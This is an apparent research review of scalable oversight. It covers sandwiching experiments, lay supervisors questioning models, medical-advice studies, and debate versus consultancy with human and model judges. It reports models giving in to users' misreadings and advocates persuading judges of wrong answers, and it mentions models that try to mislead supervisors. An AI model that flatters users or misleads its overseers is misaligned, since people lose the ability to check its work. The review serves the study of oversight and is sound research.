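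The experts must agree with the author's recorded meaning as well as with one another. If all five doctors agree that "acute" means pain of less than six weeks but the author recorded two weeks, she failed to express what she meant. Researchers can drop the item or add context that makes her meaning clear. If they add context, they have to show the revised item to the lay readers again, because a note that explains "acute" to the doctors will also explain it to everyone else.

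This requirement answers the objection, but it also excludes instructions that professionals themselves disagree about, such as the request to adjust for baseline when the data come from hospital records instead of a randomised trial. Those may be among the instructions that cause the most trouble in practice. The results will apply only to instructions that experts understand alike and lay people do not.

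### Why some items should not be divergent

If every item were divergent, a model could do well by always choosing the technical sense of a word. It would get the doctor's patient list right without having learned anything about her intent. Suppose she also asks the model to "list the wards with an acute shortage of nurses." She means a severe shortage, as any lay supervisor would assume, so a model that listed only the wards where the shortage began recently would be wrong. This instruction is non-divergent because the supervisor's reading and the doctor's meaning lead to the same output.

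Pairs like this distinguish the two kinds of model. On 50 divergent and 50 matching non-divergent items, a model that always adopts the lay reading would get only the non-divergent items right, and one that always adopts the technical reading would get only the divergent items right. Both would score 50 per cent overall, so researchers need to report the halves separately. Any combined score also depends on the proportion of each type. If nine items in ten were non-divergent, a model that had learned all its supervisors' misreadings would still score 90 per cent.

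Non-divergent items also show whether the training works. If supervisors understand an instruction but their feedback fails to improve the model's response to it, the training method is probably at fault, and misreading cannot explain poor results on the divergent items. Including non-divergent items also helps keep supervisors from looking for hidden technical meanings, which they would start to do if they found one in every instruction but have no reason to do in ordinary work.

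Researchers should use the lay pilot to decide which items are divergent, since an author may expect a misunderstanding that never happens. Some instructions will split the readers evenly. Researchers can leave these out or analyse them separately, as long as they choose between the two before training the model.

### Screening supervisors in advance

The pilot shows that typical lay readers misread an item, but the people hired as supervisors may not be typical. Bowman and colleagues dropped one unusually strong participant from each group of five after seeing the results, and acknowledged that this made it harder to notice when the model's help was useless. They could hardly have dropped these participants earlier, because participants answered questions alone only after finishing the questions with the model's help.

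A screening test before the experiment avoids the problem. For the doctor's instructions, researchers would ask candidates about any medical training or work, then have them interpret other instructions from the same field. The test should not include "acute" or any other term from the main experiment, and candidates should not learn the answers. The test should also include some plain instructions. Someone who misreads those may be careless or struggle with the language, and the experiment needs supervisors who are competent at everything except the specialism.

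Short screening tests often misclassify candidates. If researchers reject anyone who interprets at least seven of ten specialist instructions correctly, a candidate who would get half of such instructions right on average has a 17 per cent chance of being rejected, while one who would get 85 per cent right has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. With 20 instructions and a cut-off of 14, these chances fall to about 6 and 2 per cent. Some of the people accepted will also have scored low through bad luck and will do better next time, an example of regression to the mean. Researchers therefore need new instructions to measure the competence gap of the people they hire.

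Researchers have to fix the cut-off beforehand and should report the number of people rejected in the published results. If a supervisor later turns out to be a retired nurse, the main analysis should still include her. The researchers can add a second analysis without her to show whether excluding her makes a difference.

### Tasks that exceed any single expert

Some instructions cover more ground than one expert can judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* , which estimates a system's accuracy from specialists' partial verdicts, deals with multiple-choice questions in which each of K options belongs to a different specialism. The researchers pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer. A "yes" settles the question, and a "no" excludes one option. If q is the share of these "no" questions on which the system avoided the excluded option,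 its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded one 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. With K options and an accuracy of A, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" verdicts as full answers to get the same precision. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, roughly what the researchers faced when they had a model sort Japanese financial reports by industry.

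No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the verdicts from existing answer keys, so nobody ruled out a correct option by mistake. Real specialists would make such mistakes, and the formula would multiply them. With four options, the estimate falls by 3 percentage points if specialists wrongly rule out the system's correct answer on 1 per cent of the "no" questions.

The method could help to interpret a request when its author is unavailable to explain it. For example, if a factory manager once asked for a summary of "last year's exposure", a toxicologist, an insurer, a currency trader and a publicist could each judge from the context whether the manager meant the word as their own field uses it.

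Most instructions that need several experts do not offer a choice between options. A plan for a drug trial has to satisfy a cardiologist, a statistician and a lawyer, and approval from one does not show whether the other parts are sound. The study acknowledges that its "no" verdicts may have no clear meaning for open-ended problems that are hard to convert to multiple choice. It would be simpler to have each expert write one part of the instruction, record its intent and mark only that part of the output. The parts can still conflict. If the cardiologist wants a consent form that patients will finish reading and the lawyer wants one that mentions every risk, they have to agree which takes priority and record the decision before the experiment begins.

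## Lay people questioning a model: what the studies found

Nobody appears to have tested lay supervisors on instructions chosen this way, but researchers have used exam questions, short stories and medical scenarios to test whether people who question a model reach better answers than they or the model would alone. In the first such experiment, the people and the model did much better together than either did alone. In most of the later ones, people would have scored higher by accepting whatever the model said.

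### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten participants through the data-labelling company Surge AI. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other five answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY set. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a model's help, then a different 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful.

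Participants could type anything into a chat window. The software did not pass the exam question to the model, so they had to decide how to word it. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation, which was useful because the model rarely contradicted its earlier answers. For the stories, the model was given the full text, and participants had a five-minute limit. Participants then chose one of four answers and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

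The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. For the model's best result, the researchers had it reason through each question 20 times and used the attempt that a reward model scored highest. On MMLU, they also gave it five solved examples.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
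| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (MMLU, hypothesised) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people who used the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result. They outscored unaided people by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the stories.

These averages come from only four people per task and exclude two participants. Without help, those two had scored 84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY, well above the model's best scores. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

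Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor would have in practice. The researchers allowed this so that people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback may not have raised the scores much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and three of the eight participants did not improve. However, comparing halves would miss anything they learned in the first ten or twenty questions.

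The model's help made people more confident as well as more accurate. Average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 per cent on QuALITY. The group's vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81 per cent of those answers were right. The group was therefore nearly certain of 16 of its 22 wrong answers on MMLU, and of about 11 of its 14 wrong answers on QuALITY. If it had sent only its less certain MMLU answers to an expert, the expert would have seen six of the 22 mistakes.

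The participants' notes describe how they tried to catch the model's errors. Participants came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before the answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Others reset the conversation and asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question. For the stories, participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. These are sensible ways to check a model that knows more than its user, but the overall scores can't show how much they helped.

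### Answering what they knew

A simpler strategy might produce much the same scores. A participant could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answer to the rest, without ever judging whether its arguments were sound. If k is the share of questions a person knows and m is the model's accuracy on the others, the strategy scores

k + (1 − k)m.

A person who knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. The unaided MMLU score of 57.2 per cent therefore implies that k is about 0.43. If people answered the questions they knew and took the model's answer on the rest, they would score k + (1 − k)m, where m is the model's accuracy. The model also scored 57.2 per cent when asked directly, and using that figure for m gives about 76 per cent, almost exactly what the participants achieved. Using the model's best result gives 80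 per cent. For the stories, the same calculation gives between 72 and 77 per cent, and participants scored 77.

These rough estimates assume that people recognise what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions people know and those they don't. If some questions are hard for both people and the model, the strategy would score lower. But the estimates are close enough to the 2022 results that those results don't establish that people can judge a model's answers on subjects they know little about.

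Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of cross-examination in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same research group, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination explained the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers. On the stories, conversation length made no difference, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and model may have contributed different skills there.

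This evidence is suggestive at best. People probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations could end in more mistakes even if every extra message helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement on MMLU.

If they are right, the improvement will shrink as models get better. People add something only when they know an answer the model lacks, so the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m), where m is the model's score. With k at 0.43, the gain is 18 points when the model scores 57 per cent but about 2 points when it scores 95 per cent. The gain would be smaller still if better models also learned the facts that people had been supplying.

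The natural test is therefore whether a team does better than plain deference, which means accepting the model's answer every time, and many teams do not. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams usually did worse than the system when it was the stronger partner, which is the situation sandwiching is meant to study. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work, helped individual reviewers but did not make the team better than the model alone.

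Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They recruited 650 crowd workers for a study of 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker could talk to either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. On average, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the weaker model when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them. The researchers found that users phrased questions ambiguously, which lowered scores. Users also sometimes raised scores by spotting faulty reasoning, which was more common in the weaker model's answers.

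How researchers question the model on its own can decide the outcome. On a public leaderboard that requires single-letter answers, GPT-4o gets 48 per cent of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions right. It does much better when it can work through the problem in writing, as it would for an ordinary user. The 2022 score of 57.2 per cent also came from a single-letter method, so the model's best result is a fairer standard, even though ordinary participants could not have reproduced all the steps used to get it.

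### Two experiments with less prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues designed their own experiments so that participants could rely less on what they already knew. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers asked the model directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The model was GPT-3.5 according to the paper's method section, but GPT-4 according to its introduction.

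Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. They recorded a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not search the web. The researchers passed on the techniques that the 2022 participants had recommended.

Participants' first guesses were right about 55 per cent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. After talking with the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less than the model's 75 per cent. The average participant would have done better by asking the model each question once and copying its answer.

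The participants did catch some of the model's mistakes, correctly answering 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. In the other 120 cases they accepted a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance. They answered 71 per cent of all 768 questions correctly, so they must also have rejected the model's right answer about 100 times, which is called under-reliance.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant had corrected the model. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant needed only to agree. In 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This is better evidence of real oversight than the 2022 scores. It also shows why researchers should report a team's accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong. People who simply defer to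 the model catch none of its errors, so a team that catches some might be preferable, even with a lower overall score, where a missed error would do serious harm.

Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read an argument it had written for each option. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Participants who read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

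The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to spend several weeks answering 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

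The lists did not help participants, who scored 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without. Experts had judged that only about 40 per cent of the points on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked. A separate group of ten people, who only searched the web and never saw GPT-4's answers, also scored 73 per cent. Two of the ten reached 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the answers.

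Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer when they read it, and moved further towards it when they did their own research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the overall shift was smaller. Offering the last 39 participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the further shift to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

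For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in only one word, which meant "weep" in one and "cry out" in the other. GPT-4 also translated the opening words in its explanation, and listed that translation as something to check. A participant who checked it would find that GPT-4 was right about the opening, and might trust it more. But both sentences opened with the same words, so the check could not help anyone choose between them.

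### Medical scenarios and the British public

Exam questions are already written out, but a person with a real problem has to describe it to the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what difference this makes. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to respond to up to two of ten written scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions on which they based their choice.

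Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

Doctors set the answers in two stages. Three of them revised the scenarios until they agreed unanimously on the best course of action. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. For every scenario, their lists included the condition it was based on. This check resembles the expert pilot of an instruction. No independent doctors checked the course of action, which relied on agreement among the three who had revised the scenarios.

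When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in no more than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the model users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

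People did not always give the model all the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 91 to 99 per cent when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

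More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. About two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about half as many final answers did. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34 per cent were correct, and the participants listed 1.33, of which 39 per cent were correct. The participants therefore chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance.

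The model's score with the full scenario is a demanding standard, because doctors had already chosen which symptoms to mention and described them clearly. Patients at home have no such text. But the control group had the same scenarios as the model users and did at least as well, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain why using the models didn't help.

The researchers also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios from the ones people did well on. Zhou and colleagues also used a simulated user to test their method for specifying websites, and the medical results are a reason to doubt that the gains they found would carry over to people.

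People with some training can gain much more from a model than lay people do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. The students may have been better than lay people at describing a case or recognising a good suggestion. But on one case, 85 per cent of the students using the model were right and nobody in the control group was. The model probably supplied that diagnosis, so a comparison with unaided students cannot show how much the students' own judgment added.

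### When supervisors are sure of the wrong meaning

The 2022 participants who worked on the stories found the model more useful for facts than for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent details or make too much of slight evidence. This was an impression of one early model, and Bowman and colleagues published no separate scores for the two kinds of question. Interpreting a story's message also differs from working out what a doctor wants when she asks for a list of patients with acute back pain. But the best way to check answers about the stories, finding the quotation, would be little help with her request, because the supervisor can already see the word "acute" and is mistaken about what it means.

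Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest also works badly on a divergent item, because supervisors who misread it think they know the answer. Suppose 80 per cent of supervisors are sure that the doctor wants the patients who are in the most pain, and the other 20 per cent ask the model, which interprets the word correctly 90 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of supervisors would then get the right meaning, compared with 90 per cent if they had all deferred. People's own knowledge raises the team's score above the model's on exam questions, but their mistaken confidence lowers it on an item like this.

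Talking with the model might not correct a lay supervisor's misunderstanding. The medical study found that people leave out details whose importance they don't recognise. A supervisor who takes "acute" to mean "severe" might ask the model for the patients in the worst pain, and the model would never see the word that could have revealed the mistake. Even if the supervisor copied the request exactly, the model might give in when the supervisor challenged its answer. Participants in the 2022 study found that their assistant readily accepted corrections, which was useful when it had made a mistake but also led it to go along with their misunderstandings.

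An experiment on intent therefore needs plain deference, which means accepting whatever the untrained model answers, as a baseline. Researchers should give the untrained model the doctor's request and its context word for word, let it reason as it normally would, and score the result against her recorded intent. If the supervisors identify the right meaning 20 per cent of the time, the untrained model 90 per cent, and the model trained on their feedback 70 per cent, then the trained model does much better than the supervisors, but their feedback has made it worse than it was before training. Deference is useful only as a baseline, because as a method of supervision it would approve everything, including the work of a model that is trying to mislead its supervisors.

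None of these studies with human participants trained a model on the supervisors' judgments and then tested it. Recchia and colleagues came closest. After their first experiment, they showed GPT-3.5 one of each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions, on which it usually scored 75 per cent. One participant's example raised the score to 84.9 per cent, just short of the 10-point gain the researchers were looking for, and nobody else's came as close. That participant's conversations were unusually long, so the benefit may have come from giving the model more steps in which to reconsider.

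The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by their two most accurate participants, and found no improvement. This taught the model to imitate how people search, whereas the training in a sandwiching experiment rewards outputs that people approve. The researchers needed the correct answers to identify those participants, and a sandwiching experiment would not allow them to use the answers this way.

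In the first experiment, about 29 per cent of the participants' final answers were wrong, compared with 25 per cent of the model's own. More than half of the participants' wrong answers endorsed a mistake the model had made. Bowman and colleagues proposed training on a team's answers, which seems reasonable for their exam questions, where the team did better than the model, but these participants' answers would have been worse training data than the model's own.

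## Debates before lay judges: what the studies found

A supervisor who questions a single model relies on that model to expose its own mistakes. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to point them out. The two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

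Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer the researchers assigned. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this comparison as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model defends wrong answers as well as right ones. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 per cent. Beating consultancy is therefore easier than beating a judge who simply defers to a model that gives its own best answer.

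### From no benefit to a large one

In the first experiments, arguments did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used the long QuALITY stories, which Bowman and colleagues also used. They hired 14 writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to each question in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who could also search the story for 90 seconds.

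With only the story, judges were right between 62.5 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. The writers' quotations raised accuracy to between 72 and 74 per cent. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to between 68 and 72 per cent. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after being misled.

Neither writer had replied to the other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the better half of their 32 trial judges, gave them up to five minutes for each decision, and let them decline to answer. Judges answered correctly 75 per cent of the time without arguments and 72 per cent with both rounds, not a significant difference.

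Michael and colleagues obtained a benefit a year later, after hiding the story. Their judges saw nothing of it except what the debaters quoted, and the software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could put questions to the debaters and decided when to stop. They reported a probability for each answer and earned the score

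S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the debate. A judge who stays at 50 per cent scores −1 before the penalty for length. One who is 90 per cent sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so it pays to admit doubt.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. They believed dishonest consultants 40 per cent of the time, often because they could not get the consultant to reveal the relevant passage, which an opponent could quote in a debate. The debaters quoted only 3.5 per cent of the average story, so judges did not succeed by piecing together most of the text. However, judges saw the correct answer after every debate, as Bowman and colleagues' participants had after every question.

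When GPT-4 took over as the advocate, debate no longer helped judges more than consultancy did. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and was poor at defending wrong answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, it wrote 16 arguments, and a model acting as the judge chose the most persuasive. Human judges who read these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for consultancy and 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The judges received no feedback during the main test. Letting them question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

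The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in each study. A dash marks a condition that the study did not include.

| | Access to the story | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 72–74 | – | 68–72 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | up to 5 minutes | 75 | – | 72 |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | quotations only | – | 74 | 84 |
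| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | quotations only | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | quotations only | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | quotations only | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Michael and colleagues suspect that hiding the story from the judges explains much of the difference. Judges who can skim the text may learn more from it than from two short arguments, but without it they have to rely on the debate. Their debaters also had to expect another round of criticism, which made false claims riskier.

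But the later experiments also changed what debate was compared with. In 2022, judges in the comparison group saw the same quotations without the arguments, whereas in the later experiments they heard from a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Some of debate's apparent success therefore comes from the harm that a lone dishonest advocate does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of hearing both sides from that of the replies by including double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the advocates do not reply to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5 per cent of the time with one consultant, 82.2 per cent with two and 82.5 per cent with a debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent. Hearing both sides accounted for most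 of the gain, and the replies added less than 4 points.

The quotations may also matter more than the arguments, even when judges cannot see the story. In a version Khan and colleagues ran with model judges, the judges were much more accurate when the advocates could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, because any free text helped the advocate for the wrong answer. The judges were least accurate when the advocates could argue but not quote. The crowd workers in 2022 also did best with quotations alone, so the early null results and the later positive ones agree on this point.

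### When there is no text to hide

A judge who can't see the story lacks information that the debaters can supply by quoting the right sentence. More capable models will also know and understand things that no single quotation can convey. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wide range of tasks, with weaker language models as the judges. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton's team found that without hidden information, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

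One possible explanation is that a very weak judge cannot follow the arguments, while one as strong as the debaters learns nothing from them. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the advocate picks the answer it will defend. Recchia and colleagues report that other methods struggled to reliably beat even this simple arrangement, both in Kenton and colleagues' study and in their own. If the model acting as advocate is good, the judge can do well simply by deferring to it.

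### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In the hidden-story experiments, judges usually had no opinion before the debate. Michael and colleagues recorded starting probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of their debates, and they note that they did not test judges with strong existing views. A lay supervisor who misreads an instruction has such a view, so experiments with opinionated judges match that situation more closely.

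Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The advocates could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies.

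Most of debate's advantage came from the judges with mainstream views. They finished 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy, largely because consultants talked them out of correct answers. These judges went from right to wrong in 23 per cent of consultancies and 9 per cent of debates. The sceptics improved under both methods, and debate's lead of about 5 points among them was not significant.

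Debate was less effective when judges were more confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 62 per cent of wrong answers given with low confidence, 50 per cent of those given with moderate confidence and 33 per cent of those given with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected 42 per cent of the wrong answers given with strong confidence, although the difference from debate could easily be due to chance. Consultancy also overturned far more correct answers than debate did. A single advocate who happens to be right may be good at changing a firm belief, but the judge cannot tell when the advocate is right.

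Carro and colleagues' study, from October 2026, used subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of ten subtopics. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. People who believe that no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever been built will probably prefer the false statement.

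The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs before the debate and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. The judges, recruited online, picked one of two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

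In the main debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a significant gain (p = 0.028). In consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while the judges became more confident. Based on these percentages, there were probably about 92 judges in the debate condition, of whom 38 were correct before and 53 after, and about 80 in consultancy.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates what debate did. Human judges across the experiment started at 48.5 per cent, close to guessing, so the debate group's lower start may have been partly bad luck. If so, some of its improvement is regression to the mean. The final score is also modest, since 92 judges tossing coins would get 53 or more answers right about 9 per cent of the time. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between the two final scores about a quarter of the time.

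Other results from the experiment make a real effect more likely. Two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, one with other people and one with two language models. Both groups became more accurate after reading the debate, rising from 52 to 63 per cent in the first group and from 50 to 54 per cent in the second, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussions that followed added almost nothing. When the researchers combined individual judgments into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent, a significant gain and the highest final score for human judges.

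Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges would apply what they had learned from a debate to a related question. After a debate about American policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question afterwards. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, mainly because 58.4 per cent is so close to the 57.6 per cent in the main condition. But the experiment was too small to show whether it does. The score on the related question was not significantly above chance (corrected p = 1.0), and the difference between the two conditions could lie anywhere from 15 points one way to 13 the other.

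### People and models as judges

In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judges, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76 per cent. The model judges favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, and could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They were also overconfident, whereas human judges in debates tended to be underconfident.

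Models did better on subjects they already knew about. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges and 69.8 per cent for models without a role. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, most of the commercial models chose the true statement more than 80 per cent of the time before reading anything.

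Debate had mixed effects on the model judges. It raised GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, a significant gain, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79 per cent, which was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The researchers suggest that Sonnet may be too similar to the debaters to learn from them and that the small models are too weak to evaluate the arguments. This is a guess, since they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters.

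They also gave some models a false belief through the prompt, much as a researcher might give a small model a misreading so that it can stand in for a lay supervisor. In this condition, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20 per cent. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Models may have kept or abandoned the false belief because they were following one of these instructions, so neither result shows how a person who sincerely holds the belief would respond.

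### Debating what an author meant

Suppose two advocates debate the doctor's request for a list of patients with acute back pain. One says she wants the patients whose pain began recently, and the other says she wants those in the most pain. The first can quote a medical dictionary and the second an ordinary one. Both quotations are genuine, but they show only that "acute" has two senses. A story contains the evidence for answering a question about it, but the doctor's meaning is in a record that neither the advocates nor the judge may see. The advocates have to argue from context, such as the rest of her message, and from how doctors usually write.

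That is enough for other doctors, who know how their profession uses the word, but may not be enough for a lay judge. If one advocate claims that doctors use "acute" to mean "recent", the other can truthfully reply that doctors also complain of acute staff shortages. The judge may not know that doctors use the technical sense for pain and the everyday sense for staffing.

Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates in which advocates can present verified evidence. Without it, they warn, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct. Here, an advocate might make up a claim that the doctor is setting up a pain clinic and wants to see the worst cases first. The opponent could point out that her message mentions no clinic, but couldn't prove that she has no such plan. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving both advocates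 a collection of the hospital's earlier messages, along with software to confirm quotations from it. The lay readers in the pilot would then need the same collection.

In the story debates, Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Debaters rated about 10 per cent of the questions as completely arguable, and the researchers note that in those cases the judge was really deciding what the writer had in mind. Judges also misread the question in 17 per cent of the debates they got wrong, or about four debates, and in 4 per cent of the consultancies. These numbers are too small for a comparison, but they show that a judge can follow two opposing arguments and still misread the question.

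In the studies of COVID-19 claims and of the stories, people often believed a lone consultant who defended a wrong answer. The same danger should exist when the question is what an instruction meant. A supervisor who already misreads "acute" would probably find it even harder to resist a consultant who defended the same misreading. A debate should help, because the supervisor would learn that another reading exists.

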